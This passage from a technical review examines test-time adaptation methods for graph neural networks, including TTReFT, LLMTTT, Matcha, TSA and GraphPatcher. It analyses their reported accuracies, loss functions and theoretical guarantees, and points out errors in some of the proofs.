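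Zhang and colleagues call this an adversarial attack, but an attacker would choose the edges that do the most damage, as in Jin and colleagues' experiment on ogb-arxiv. The Cora experiment shows only that correcting features without labels gives some protection against accidental errors in the edges.

### One correction for all nodes, or one for each?

In Fang and colleagues' basic method, all nodes share a single prompt vector. A second version gives each node its own mixture of 5 to 20 learned vectors, with weights that depend on the node's features. GOAT's adapter is similar, but it trains without labels and computes its vectors from the test graph.

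Fang and colleagues trained both versions with labels, on tasks such as predicting the properties of molecules. Separate corrections did better than the shared vector in 26 of 36 experiments, but the difference was small. The average gain over ordinary fine-tuning of the network's weights was 1.6 points with separate corrections and 1.1 with the shared vector.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on HIV, a dataset of molecules, using GOAT's loss and no labels. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A shared vector changed the score by 0.01 points, and choosing from a small dictionary of vectors did no better. Corrections based on subgraphs raised the score by 1.52 points, and a separate correction for each node raised it by 2.35.

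The GOAT paper concludes that node classification needs a separate correction for each node, but its experiment classified whole molecules. For whole-graph outputs, the theorem it cites implies that a shared vector is as powerful as separate corrections in a linear network. The difference in the experiment must therefore come from the non-linear layers or from the difficulty of finding a good shared vector without labels.

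A later paper, *PromptDyG* (Ai, Niu and colleagues, 2026), found almost no difference. It studied graphs that change over time, such as networks of messages or Bitcoin trades, where the task is to predict which links will appear in the next snapshot. PromptDyG freezes the graph neural network at each time step and adds a learned vector to each node's features. Its surrogate loss applies a softmax to each node's embedding and minimises the entropy of the result, so that one entry comes to dominate.

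Ai and colleagues argue that lowering the entropy makes linked nodes more similar and unlinked nodes less similar. The argument depends on linked nodes already having the same largest entry. If a node's largest entry is the wrong one, lowering the entropy reinforces the error, as it can in Tent.

Each method's score is its mean reciprocal rank. A true link scores 1 if the network ranks it above 1,000 random false ones, ½ if it comes second, and so on. PromptDyG scored highest on all six datasets, with an average of 0.279, compared with 0.267 for GTrans, 0.263 for the unadapted network and 0.249 for Tent.

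Ai and colleagues varied the number of separate vectors from one shared by all nodes to one for each node, and the scores hardly changed. They therefore recommend a single shared vector for large graphs. Their data split may explain this result. They randomly assign 80% of each snapshot's edges to training and 10% to testing, and the network receives only the test edges at test time. Nodes then have about an eighth as many neighbours as in training. This affects most nodes in a similar way, so one correction for all of them may be enough.

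A shared vector would also be a natural baseline on the EERM graphs, where part of the shift can be the same for every node. Zhang and colleagues report the comparison between shared and separate corrections only for HIV, not for Cora or Photo.

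## TTReFT: correcting hidden representations

TTReFT (Test-Time Representation FineTuning) corrects the hidden representations between a network's layers, mainly for nodes with uncertain predictions. It leaves the trained weights and the input features unchanged, whereas GTrans and GOAT change the features before they enter the network. *Beyond Parameter Finetuning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea from ReFT, a language-model method that had matched full retraining while changing less than 1% of a model's representations.

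### Selecting nodes and correcting them

TTReFT works as follows:

1. Run the frozen network on the test graph and compute the entropy of each node's prediction.
2. Select nodes at random, with a probability that rises with their entropy.
3. Correct the selected nodes' hidden representations in one or more layers.
4. Hide the features of some nodes and train the correction so that a small extra network, the decoder, can reconstruct them.
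5. Classify the nodes with the frozen network and the trained correction.

TTReFT selects a node with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10(E − E₀))), where E is the node's entropy and E₀ is a threshold. With three classes and a threshold of 0.5, a node with predicted probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has entropy 0.39 and a 25% chance of selection. A node with a predicted probability of one third for each class has a chance of over 99%.

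The correction in step 3 is

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where

- h is the node's hidden representation, with d numbers.
- R is a trained matrix with r rows. The rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
- W and b are a second trained matrix, the same size as R, and a vector of r numbers. This W is separate from the network's own weights.

Rh gives the components of h along the r directions in R. Wh + b gives new values for those components, and Rᵀ converts the difference between the new and old values into a change in h.

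In an example with d = 2 and r = 1, suppose that h = (2, 1), R = (0.6, 0.8), W = (0.5, 0) and b = 0. The current measurement is Rh = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the new one is Wh + b = 1. The difference is −1, so the correction is (−0.6, −0.8) and h′ = (1.4, 0.2). The measurement along R is now 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1, as intended. The measurement along (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to R, stays at −1.

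If W = R and b = −0.4, every selected node moves by 0.4 in the same direction. This can undo a shift that all nodes share, but only on the selected ones. With other values of W, the correction depends on the node's hidden representation h. Two selected nodes with the same h always get the same correction, whereas GTrans can adjust each node's features separately.

The choice of layer also matters. The best setting corrected the first layer on Cora and the second and third layers on Citeseer. On Cora, any later round of message passing would carry the first-layer correction to neighbours, including unselected ones.

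The rank r ranged from 2 on ogb-arxiv to 32 on Citeseer and Pubmed. At rank 32 in a layer with 64 channels, R, W and b would hold 4,128 numbers, slightly more than a full 64 × 64 weight matrix. According to the paper's text, a rank of 4 is enough on Cora and Pubmed, but the best settings it lists are 8 for Cora and 32 for Pubmed.

### Training the correction without labels

TTReFT hides more features where it has selected more nodes. A node is hidden with probability

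ρ(β + (1 − β)C/C_max)

where C is the number of its neighbours that TTReFT has selected and C_max is the largest such number in the graph. On Cora, ρ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, so the probability runs from 0.35 for a node with no selected neighbours to 0.7 for the node with the most. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a response to the local density of corrections, but C is a count. A paper with 40 neighbours, 4 of them selected, gets the same probability as a paper with 4 neighbours that are all selected.

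The reconstruction loss for a hidden node is (1 − cos(x, z))^γ, where x is the node's true feature vector and z is the reconstructed one. With γ = 2, a cosine of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.04 and a cosine of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.64, so training concentrates on the badly reconstructed nodes. The full loss adds 0.1 times the entropy of the predictions, the quantity that Tent minimises.

Neither term uses labels or training data, and the features being reconstructed come from the shifted test graph. If every feature has risen by 0.4, a good reconstruction includes the rise, so removing it from the hidden representations would not generally lower the loss. The loss is lower for representations from which a node's features can be inferred with the help of its neighbours. Whether this also improves classification depends on the graph.

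The T3R experiments provide some support, since filling in hidden node features was the self-supervised task that best matched the main task. But that main task was predicting a water network's next measurements, which is much closer to filling in features than classifying papers by subject is.

### What the theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem for SGC, the simplified GCN. They assume that the network is perfect on the training data and that the test features are Qx, where x holds the original features and Q is orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. The theorem therefore doesn't cover adding 0.4 to every feature, which is neither a rotation nor a reflection.

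The theorem uses a simpler correction, (1 − α)Qx + αUVQx, where UV is a low-rank matrix and α sets the strength. It states that some α above 0 gives a lower classification risk than α = 0, which means no correction. The main assumption is

average of ‖UVQx − x‖² < average of ‖Qx − x‖²

The theorem assumes that the fully corrected features are already closer to the originals than the uncorrected ones are. It gives no reason to expect that training on masked features will find such a correction.

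Even with a suitable UV, the conclusion does not follow from this assumption. Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean 0 and variance 1, and the network uses only the first. Q reverses the sign of the second, so the predictions are still correct. Let UV restore the second feature's sign but set the first feature to 0. The average squared distance from the original features falls from 4 to 1, so the assumption holds. But any α above 0 shrinks the first feature and makes the predictions worse.

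The proof wrongly assumes that a smaller average distance guarantees lower risk. The version in the main text avoids the counterexample by adding the condition that U and V counteract Q "in the prediction-relevant subspace". This condition largely assumes the theorem's conclusion that a useful correction exists.

### HomoTTT and LLMTTT

Two earlier methods from largely the same team change the network's weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced HomoTTT in *A Fully Test-Time Training Framework for Semi-Supervised Node Classification*. It updates the weights with a contrastive loss, using altered versions of the test graph that take homophily into account. To guard against harmful updates, it then uses homophily to choose between the original and adapted models.

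LLMTTT, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Training on Graphs with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, gets labels for some test nodes from a language model:

1. Shortlist the nodes with the highest prediction entropy, then choose those that are most representative of the graph and its features. The budget is about 10% of the test nodes.
2. Give the language model each node's text and a few labelled training examples, and ask for a class and a confidence score.
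3. Discard doubtful labels while keeping a mix of classes, and train the network on the rest.
4. Continue training on the unlabelled nodes, so that predictions agree when some edges are missing. Confident predictions count for more.

The language model, GPT-3.5, correctly labelled 67% of Cora papers, 74% of Citeseer papers and 91% of Pubmed papers. A GCN is usually much more accurate than this on Cora, but such labels can help on the nodes where the GCN is weakest, since it was right on only 40% of the Cora papers with the highest entropy. Current language models would probably label more accurately.

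Accurate labels mattered more on some graphs than on others. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the language model's answers with labels of known accuracy. Raising the share of correct labels from 60% to 100% improved LLMTTT from 71.2% to 79.2% on Citeseer, but by only half a point on Cora.

### Results on the concept-degree splits

In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues applied GOOD's concept split by degree to five graphs and used a GCN as the backbone. Their Cora is the usual seven-class graph, not the 70-class GOOD-Cora. The LLMTTT row comes from the LLMTTT paper, whose scores for Tent, HomoTTT, GTrans and EERM match those in this comparison. TAR is a training method that reweights the nodes.

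| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EERM | 88.44 | 69.30 | out of memory |
| TAR | 87.74 | 73.79 | 84.74 |
| Tent | 87.21 | 70.48 | 85.09 |
| HomoTTT | 87.04 | 70.48 | 85.09 |
| GTrans | 85.75 | 69.43 | 79.64 |
| LLMTTT | 88.53 | 79.67 | 86.22 |
| TTReFT | 88.77 | 75.80 | 86.89 |

TTReFT scored highest of the methods tested in its own paper on all five graphs, but that paper did not compare it with LLMTTT. LLMTTT scored nearly 4 points higher than TTReFT on Citeseer and about 4 points higher on ogb-arxiv (73.8% against 69.6%), and the two were within a point on the other three graphs. LLMTTT also had more information, including the papers' text, some training labels and an outside model.

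The differences on Cora are small. Of the 837 papers in the test set, TTReFT correctly classifies 13 more than Tent and 3 more than EERM. The TTReFT paper reports a spread of ±0.01 for its method on Cora over five runs. That cannot be in percentage points, because one test paper classified differently in one run would already give a spread of about 0.05.

TTReFT's advantage on Pubmed depends on a decoder that uses the edges and on the constraints on R. It scored 84.15% with a decoder that ignores the edges and 83.67% without the constraints, both below Tent. The unconstrained formula, h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b), can produce every correction that the constrained one can, by setting W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R, so the constraints must help by making training more stable or by preventing bad corrections.

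On Pubmed, adaptation took 5.8 seconds with TTReFT, 28.4 with Tent and 35.1 with HomoTTT. Tent's longer time is surprising, since it adjusts very few parameters and runs no decoder.

### Did GTrans lower accuracy?

GTrans scored below Tent on all three citation graphs, by 5.5 points on Pubmed. But the table doesn't include the unadapted GCN, so GTrans may have lowered accuracy or raised it by less than Tent did.

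The LLMTTT paper reports that the unadapted GCN's accuracy on random samples of nodes is 89.4% on Cora, 71.6% on Citeseer and 80.4% on Pubmed. GTrans's accuracy is 3.6, 2.2 and 0.8 points below these figures. If the samples are the same size as the labelling budgets of 83, 84 and 600 nodes, their standard errors are about 3.4, 4.9 and 1.6 points, so chance could explain all three differences. The samples may also come from a different split.

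Tent and HomoTTT also have the same score as each other on both Citeseer and Pubmed. If neither method changed any predictions there, their scores equal those of the unadapted network, and GTrans lost 1.1 points on Citeseer and 5.5 on Pubmed. That assumption is doubtful for Citeseer, where both methods changed the network substantially in a separate test of forgetting.

Both clues suggest that GTrans did some harm, but neither is conclusive. The GTrans score on Citeseer may be a copying error, because the LLMTTT paper reports the same score, 69.43 ± 0.23, on two different Citeseer splits, while every other method's scores differ between the two splits by at least 2.6 points.

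Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Test-Time Adaptation of Graph Neural Networks under Distribution Shifts* that, on the concept split by degree of the real GOOD-Cora graph, GTrans raised a GCN from 59.5% to 60.7% and a GAT from 62.0% to 64.3%. Tent raised the GCN to 60.9% but lowered the GAT to 60.3%.

Results with a much larger model are also mixed. *Divide-and-conquer Test-time Adaptation With Retrieval-augmentation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted GraphCLIP, a model pretrained on many graphs whose nodes carry text. The paper's own method is DORA. The last three graphs in the table are Amazon co-purchase or co-view graphs with text, and differ from the earlier Amazon-Photo and Amazon-Computers.

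| Graph | Unadapted | Tent | GTrans | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 67.31 | 64.27 | 69.37 | 70.29 |
| Citeseer | 63.13 | 63.06 | 66.98 | 67.82 |
| Ele-Photo | 53.40 | 44.90 | 54.83 | 54.93 |
| Ele-Computers | 62.04 | 49.35 | 61.16 | 63.25 |
| Books-History | 53.88 | 24.99 | 50.92 | 54.69 |

GTrans raised accuracy on both citation graphs but lowered it on two of the three Amazon graphs. Tent lowered accuracy far more, halving it on Books-History.

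DORA prompts a language model to summarise each node from its text and surroundings, and builds new features that combine the text with the graph structure. It then adapts in gradual stages. Most of the improvement on Cora came from the new features, which alone raised accuracy to 70.05%. The gradual adaptation added another 0.24 points.

### Forgetting

A network that adapts to new data may get worse on the data it was originally trained on, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues adapted the networks to the shifted test data, then tested them again on the original data.

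| Graph | Original accuracy | Tent | HomoTTT | TTReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 96.17% | −0.31% | −0.11% | 0 |
| Citeseer | 99.34% | −21.13% | −25.32% | 0 |
| Pubmed | 94.53% | −0.41% | −0.13% | 0 |

The losses are serious only on Citeseer, where HomoTTT did worse than Tent despite its safeguard. The original accuracy of 99.34% is far above the 70% to 80% that GCNs usually reach on unseen Citeseer papers, so the original data probably include the papers the network was trained on. If so, part of the loss comes from forgetting memorised labels, which matters less than losing accuracy on new papers from the old distribution.

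TTReFT's result is zero because the trained weights never change, so removing the correction restores the original network exactly. The same is true of GTrans, GOAT and FRGNN. Tent's user can also restore the original network by keeping a copy of its weights. T3R, by Truong and colleagues, always restores the trained weights before each new test sample.

Forgetting is harder to avoid when old and new data arrive mixed and nobody knows which is which. The correction would then have to stay on, and it could also change uncertain nodes from the original distribution. Forgetting of exactly zero on every graph suggests that the test did not cover this case.

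### Are the uncertain nodes the right ones?

On Pubmed, Zhang and colleagues compared three choices of which nodes to correct. Correcting only the most uncertain 10% gave the highest accuracy, followed by correcting all the test nodes, and then by correcting every node, including the training nodes. They suggest that correcting the training nodes adds noise. Correcting only the uncertain nodes also gave higher accuracy than correcting none.

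The LLMTTT experiments measured the unadapted GCN's accuracy on the highest-entropy tenth of the test nodes and on a random sample, which gives an idea of how many misclassified nodes this selection can include.

| Graph | Accuracy, highest-entropy tenth | Accuracy, random sample | Share of all errors in that tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 39.8% | 89.4% | about 56% |
| Citeseer | 36.9% | 71.6% | about 22% |
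| Pubmed | 48.3% | 80.4% | about 26% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. On Citeseer, for example, the tenth of nodes selected by entropy has an error rate of 63.1%, so it contributes 6.3 points of the 28.4% total error, or about 22%. These shares are rough because the random samples are small. The nodes selected by entropy are clearly more likely to be misclassified, but on Citeseer and Pubmed about three quarters of the errors are on other nodes.

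Correcting every error in the most uncertain tenth of nodes would raise accuracy on Citeseer by only 6.3 points, and TTReFT scored 5.3 points higher than Tent on that dataset. If Tent's score is close to the unadapted model's, TTReFT probably selected more than a tenth of the nodes or also changed predictions for the neighbours of the nodes it selected.

Selection by entropy misses confident mistakes, which can be common under concept shift, when familiar inputs go with new labels. Adaptation can also create confident mistakes. Suppose a node has class probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first class is wrong. Minimising entropy may change them to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The prediction is still wrong, but the node's entropy has fallen from 1.08 to 0.39, so a new round of selection would probably skip it.

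In the DORA study, Jin and colleagues track this problem by counting the nodes that the model misclassifies with high certainty as adaptation proceeds. The same count would be informative for TTReFT, which uses entropy in both its loss and its selection, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether a correction makes the model more confident in its errors.

### T3R and the case for deeper updates

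TTReFT is based on the idea that a small change to a few representations is enough. T3R instead updates nearly the whole network. Ordinary test-time training updates the early layers that the main task shares with a self-supervised task but leaves the main task's own layers fixed, which Truong and colleagues argue limits adaptation.

The main task's layers have no gradient at test time because there are no labels. During training, when both tasks have gradients, T3R therefore learns rotation matrices for each layer that align the two gradients. For instance, if the main gradient is (1, 0) and the self-supervised one is (0, 1), a quarter turn aligns them. At test time, T3R rotates the self-supervised gradient in the same way and uses the result in place of the missing main-task gradient. Only the final classification layer and the main task's rotation matrices stay fixed.

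Compared with no adaptation, T3R reduced the root-mean-square error on water networks by up to 38%. On two molecule datasets, it improved the classification score by a relative 9% to 50%. The accuracy of the substitute gradient depends on the rotation learned from the training data, and a large shift could change the relation between the two tasks.

These results do not contradict TTReFT's, since the two methods were tested on different graphs. T3R has to be part of the original training, so it cannot adapt a GCN that is already trained, whereas TTReFT can, provided the user has access to the network's hidden layers and gradients.

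## Shifts in neighbourhoods that feature correction may miss

A network can lose much of its accuracy even if every node's own features stay as they were in training. Suppose one feature averages +1 in class P and −1 in class Q, with independent, normally distributed noise of variance 1 at each node. Every node has five neighbours. Four of them share its class in the training graph, but only two do in the test graph. Homophily therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the feature's expected average over a P node's neighbours falls from 0.6 to −0.2.

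The network mixes a node's own value with its neighbours' average and predicts P if the result is positive. The table shows how the weight on the node's own value affects the accuracy and the expected result for a P node.

| Weight on own value | Result, training graph | Accuracy | Result, test graph | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 95% | 0.10 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 93% | 0.40 | 77% |
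| 1 (neighbours ignored) | 1.00 | 84% | 1.00 | 84% |

Raising one weight from 0.25 to 0.5 recovers half of the lost accuracy without changing any node features. Subtracting the neighbours' average from the node's own value works even better on the test graph, giving 1.2 for a P node and an accuracy of 86%.

The simplest feature corrections do not help here. Adding the same number to every node's features moves both classes in the same direction, and multiplying every feature by the same number enlarges the errors as much as the signal. FRGNN's prototypes would not help either, because they strengthen the neighbours' signal, which now points to the wrong class.

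A separate correction for each node could have the same effect as a new weight. If M is the matrix that mixes the values with the old weight and M′ is the matrix that does so with the new weight, the features X′ = M⁻¹M′X give the old network the output that the new weight would give. This fails if M has no inverse, as with a GCN on two papers that cite only each other. If M has an inverse, the only new information the correction requires is the right weight, but it has to use that weight to make a coordinated change to the whole graph's features.

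### What a new classifier can and cannot recover

*Matcha* (Bao, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), first posted as AdaRC and published at ICLR in 2025, changes the weight directly. The paper separates structure shifts from attribute shifts, in which the features of nodes in a given class change. Among structure shifts, it concentrates on changes in homophily and degree.

They then divide the loss of accuracy into two parts. Replacing the network's final classifier with the best one for the test graph would remove the first part. The second part would remain, because the classes overlap in the hidden representations and no classifier can separate them.

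For a one-layer network and two classes like P and Q, they prove that these parts correspond to the two kinds of shift. A new classifier can recover the whole loss if both class averages move by the same small vector, but none of it if nodes have fewer neighbours or a smaller share of same-class neighbours. In the example, the P and Q nodes have expected results of 0.10 and −0.10, so zero is still the best boundary, but the two classes are too close together.

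The second result assumes that homophily stays above one half. In the example it still holds at 0.4, but it fails at 0.2, where a P node's expected result is −0.2. The two classes have then, on average, switched sides of the decision boundary, so swapping their labels would raise accuracy from 32% to 68%. A large fall in homophily can therefore damage both the representations and the classifier.

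### How Matcha adjusts the weight on neighbours

If a node's own value has weight 1, the best weight on its neighbours' average in this model is

γ = d(2h − 1)

where d is the number of neighbours and h is homophily. With five neighbours, γ is 3 at a homophily of 0.8, which is the same as a weight of 0.25 on the node's own value. At 0.4 it is −1, the subtraction that gave 86%. Even the best weight leaves accuracy 9 points below the training graph's 95%, because the neighbours now carry less information about the class.

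The formula also gives more weight to the neighbours' average when the degree is higher, because an average over ten neighbours is much less noisy than the value of a single neighbour. In an example from Bao and colleagues, where all neighbours share a class, reducing the degree from 10 to 1 lowers accuracy to 87% with the old weight and 92% with the new one.

On a real test graph h is unknown, because it depends on the labels. Matcha therefore learns the weights with a surrogate loss. The main backbone is GPR, which combines a node's initial representation with versions spread over one, two or more steps:

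Z = γ₀H⁽⁰⁾ + γ₁ÂH⁽⁰⁾ + … + γ_K Â^K H⁽⁰⁾

Matcha changes only the numbers γ₀ to γ_K, of which there are ten in most of the experiments. In each round it

1. predicts class probabilities for all nodes, either with the network alone or with another adaptation method such as Tent
2. computes the centre of each predicted class in Z, with the probabilities as weights
3. adjusts the γ values to reduce the spread within classes divided by the total spread.

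Suppose the network assigns two nodes with values 1 and 3 to class P, and two with values −1 and −3 to class Q. The class centres are 2 and −2. The squared distances to the centres add up to 4 and those to the overall mean to 20, so the loss is 4/20, or 0.2. If the values become 1.5, 2.5, −1.5 and −2.5, the loss falls to 1/17, or about 0.06. Multiplying all the values by ten would bring the entropy of the predictions close to zero without separating the classes any better, but it leaves the loss unchanged.

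Like GTrans's loss, it cannot reveal which group belongs to which class, so that information has to come from the frozen classifier.

Matcha requires a network with adjustable weights of this kind, such as the jump probability α in APPNP. Kipf and Welling's GCN has no such weight, so a feature correction might be a useful substitute there.

### Matcha with and without other methods

Bao and colleagues tested Matcha on synthetic two-class graphs and on Syn-Cora, which has features from real Cora papers but artificial edges, so that the experimenter can set the homophily. Syn-Products is a similar graph of products. The last two columns are for Matcha combined with another method.

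| Shift | Unadapted | Tent | GTrans | Matcha | Tent + Matcha | GTrans + Matcha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, homophily 0.8 → 0.2 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.0 | 89.7 | 89.9 | 89.5 |
| Synthetic, homophily 0.2 → 0.8 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 77.3 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 90.3 |
| Synthetic, degree 10 → 2 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 87.9 |
| Homophily 0.8 → 0.2 and attributes | 61.1 | 74.4 | 71.6 | 85.3 | 90.1 | 88.9 |
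| Homophily 0.2 → 0.8 and attributes | 72.6 | 79.6 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 91.2 | 76.9 |
| Syn-Cora, homophily 0.8 → 0.2 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 79.0 | 78.9 | 83.5 |
| Syn-Products, homophily 0.8 → 0.2 | 37.8 | 29.1 | 43.9 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 71.8 |
| ogb-arxiv | 41.1 | 34.5 | 41.3 | 41.7 | 35.2 | 41.8 |

The first and fourth rows test feature correction fairly directly. When only homophily fell, GTrans gained 0.4 points, even though it can delete edges as well as change features. When the features shifted too, it gained 10.5 points. It did better on Syn-Cora and Syn-Products, but still much worse than Matcha.

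The fifth row shows that Matcha has the opposite weakness. It gained only 2 points alone, while Tent and Matcha together gained nearly 19, far more than the sum of their separate gains. This is probably because Tent removes the shared attribute shift, which gives Matcha better predictions for forming its groups.

The evidence from graphs with real edges is much weaker. Matcha gained only 0.7 points on ogb-arxiv and 0.6 on Twitch-E, a set of social networks, even though Bao and colleagues deleted some same-class edges from the test graphs to create a shift. Their largest gain, 32 points, is on Syn-Products, which they list among the "real-world datasets" although its edges are artificial.

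Also adapting the weights that process the features did not help. The surrogate loss fell, but accuracy on Syn-Products rose at first and then declined. With APPNP as the backbone, adapting only α raised accuracy on Syn-Cora from 70.2% to 80.6%.

### TSA: reweighting individual edges

Matcha gives all neighbours at the same distance the same weight. TSA (Test-Time Structural Alignment) lets an edge's weight depend on the classes of the two nodes it connects. *Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; published at AISTATS in 2026) describes the method's three steps.

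The first step makes the mix of classes among a node's neighbours look as it did in training. A message from a class j node to a class i node receives the weight

share of class j among the neighbours of class i nodes in the training graph ÷ the same share in the test graph

In the example with P and Q, same-class neighbours get 0.8/0.4 = 2 and the others get 0.2/0.6 = ⅓. The neighbour average of a P node becomes (2 × 2 − 3 × ⅓)/5 = 0.6, the same as in training. The average is noisier than before because it relies mainly on two neighbours, but accuracy would recover from 59% to 92% with the original weight of 0.25.

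This calculation uses the true classes, which the network is supposed to predict. If the network wrongly assigns the central P node to Q, the two P neighbours get a weight of ⅓ and the three Q neighbours a weight of 2. The neighbour average falls to −1.07 and the combined result to −0.55, so the correction reinforces the mistake. TSA therefore reweights an edge only if the predictions at both ends have low entropy, but this does not protect against confident errors.

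The second step adjusts how much each layer relies on a node's neighbours rather than on the node itself. The adjustment depends on the node's degree, and TSA learns it by treating each node's most probable class as its label. The learned weights on neighbours were lower in the first layer than in later ones, and higher for nodes with many neighbours.

The third step moves the decision boundary with an existing method. Besides Tent, Hsu and colleagues use T3A, which assigns each node to the nearest class average among the test predictions, and LAME, which adjusts the predicted probabilities so that similar nodes get similar labels. TSA also runs the chosen method once at the start to improve the predictions for the first two steps.

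Changing a node's features cannot reproduce the effect of the edge weights one edge at a time, because it alters what the node sends to all its neighbours. Corrections chosen jointly for all nodes could often produce the same output, but they would also need reliable classes for both ends of each edge and the class shares from the training graph. The main difficulty is obtaining reliable classes, since the shares are easy to supply and take only 49 numbers for Cora's seven classes.

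### The error bound

Hsu and colleagues base the first step on a theorem about the change in error between the training and test graphs:

change in error ≤ B · (L + N) + F

where

- B is the error rate of the worst class on the training graph.
- L is the total change in class frequencies.
- N is the largest relative change in a neighbour share, averaged over the test nodes' classes.
- F is a term for feature shift, which they say is zero if the features within each class keep their distribution.

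The example with P and Q contradicts this bound. The share of same-class neighbours halves, a relative change of 0.5, and the share of other-class neighbours triples, a relative change of 2, so N is 2. B is about 0.05, and L and F are zero. Under the bound, the error can rise by at most 10 points, but it rises by 36, from 5% to 41%.

The proof wrongly assumes that, once the classes of a node and one neighbour are known, only a feature shift can change the chance of an error. That chance also depends on the node's other neighbours, whose classes have changed too. The bound can still hold if F includes this effect, but then it no longer separates feature shift from structure shift. The reweighting does not depend on the theorem, as the restored average of 0.6 shows.

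### How much the edge weights contribute

The table gives accuracies with GraphSAGE as the backbone. The synthetic graphs have three classes and unchanged features. MAG is a set of citation graphs, one per country, in which the network predicts the venue that published each paper. The MAG figures are averages over ten pairs of countries. In the last two rows, the network is trained on arXiv papers up to 2011 and tested on those from 2016–2018, or trained on the ACM citation network and tested on the DBLP one.

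| Test | Unadapted | GTrans | Tent | T3A | TSA with Tent | TSA with T3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, larger neighbour shift | 61.1 | 72.4 | 77.1 | 59.8 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| MAG | 28.5 | 28.3 | 26.4 | 42.8 | 26.7 | 43.9 |
| ogb-arxiv | 51.7 | 52.6 | 53.2 | 48.0 | 53.6 | 49.2 |
| ACM → DBLP | 52.5 | 49.7 | 53.4 | 52.5 | 54.1 | 52.6 |

On the synthetic graphs, TSA raised T3A's accuracy by 21 points. On MAG, T3A alone gained 14.3 points and TSA added only 1.1 more. Most of the recoverable loss in accuracy between countries therefore came from the classifier, probably because the mix of classes differs.

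Matching the training graph's neighbourhoods also mattered little on MAG. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the stored class shares with equal shares for all classes, accuracy fell by 0.1 points on both pairs of countries they tested.

The choice of boundary method made a larger difference. T3A was far better than Tent on MAG but clearly worse on ogb-arxiv, and a user without test labels has no safe way to choose between them. TSA also needs labelled validation data to set its entropy threshold.

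GTrans gained 11 points on the synthetic graphs, where only the neighbours had changed, compared with 0.4 points in the Matcha experiments. The two experiments used different backbones and numbers of classes, and neither separated the effect of GTrans's feature changes from that of its edge deletions. Feature correction may therefore still help with structure shifts, though Tent gained more than GTrans on the synthetic graphs and adjusted far fewer parameters.

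Hsu and colleagues also tested Matcha with GPR, always in combination with another method. From ACM to DBLP, Matcha with Tent scored 78.6%, the best result and 22 points above the unadapted network. On arXiv papers from 2014–2016, after training on papers up to 2011, the unadapted network scored 56.5%, T3A 40.5% and Matcha with T3A 26.9%. In one particle-physics test, adding Matcha reduced T3A's F1 score from 71 to zero. Hsu and colleagues attribute such failures to changes in the mix of classes, which can degrade the representations that Matcha is meant to group. They do not report results for Matcha alone, so it is hard to tell how often the problem began with the other method.

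TSA uses one table of weights for the whole graph, so if homophily falls in one research field and rises in another, the average correction may suit neither. Hsu and colleagues found that TSA helped little when the features shifted much more than the connections.

### GraphPatcher: adding neighbours to poorly connected nodes

Differences in degree can cause errors even within a single graph, because a network that works well for papers with many citation links may do badly for papers with one or two. *GraphPatcher* (Ju, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the trained network fixed and gives nodes with few links extra, artificial neighbours, whose features come from a small second network called the generator.

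They train the generator by damaging neighbourhoods on purpose:

1. Take a node and make several copies of its neighbourhood, deleting each neighbour with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3.
2. Start from the most damaged copy and let the generator add one artificial neighbour.
3. Adjust the generator so that the frozen network's prediction for the node resembles its prediction on the next, less damaged copy.
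4. Add further neighbours in the same way, until the prediction resembles the one for the complete neighbourhood.

Because the deletions are random, each step compares the prediction with the predictions on ten copies damaged to the same degree. At test time, the generator adds neighbours to the original neighbourhoods, and the gains level off after about four additions.

Ju and colleagues report accuracy separately for the third of nodes with the lowest degree and the third with the highest. They use a two-layer GCN as the backbone, and Amazon-Photo is the only co-purchase graph they test.

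| Graph | Low-degree nodes | High-degree nodes | All nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 73.3 → 78.1 | 86.8 → 88.0 | 81.2 → 84.2 |
| Citeseer | 64.9 → 67.3 | 77.3 → 76.7 | 70.5 → 71.7 |
| Pubmed | 76.9 → 79.0 | 80.8 → 83.8 | 79.1 → 81.1 |
| Amazon-Photo | 75.6 → 77.8 | 84.1 → 84.2 | 80.4 → 81.2 |

Accuracy on low-degree nodes rose by 2 to 5 points, and accuracy on high-degree nodes fell only on Citeseer, by 0.6 points. In the same comparison, GTrans changed the low-degree scores on these four graphs by less than 0.2 points. The abstract's gains of up to 6.5% for low-degree nodes and 3.6% overall are relative increases on Cora, equal to 4.8 and 3.0 points.

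On Pubmed, high-degree nodes gained more than low-degree ones, so the gap between them widened from 4.0 to 4.9 points. Part of the benefit there must come from something other than making up for missing neighbours.

A feature change could often replace an artificial neighbour. Suppose a node has the value −0.4 and its only neighbour has 0.6, so their average is 0.1. Adding an artificial neighbour with the value 1.3 raises the average to 0.5. Changing the node's own value to 0.4 also gives an average of 0.5, but in the full graph it changes the real neighbour's average too. GraphPatcher avoids this by treating each node's neighbourhood as a separate small graph. A feature correction that did the same would need information about how the network's prediction changes as a neighbourhood becomes more complete, which the generator learns from the deletions.

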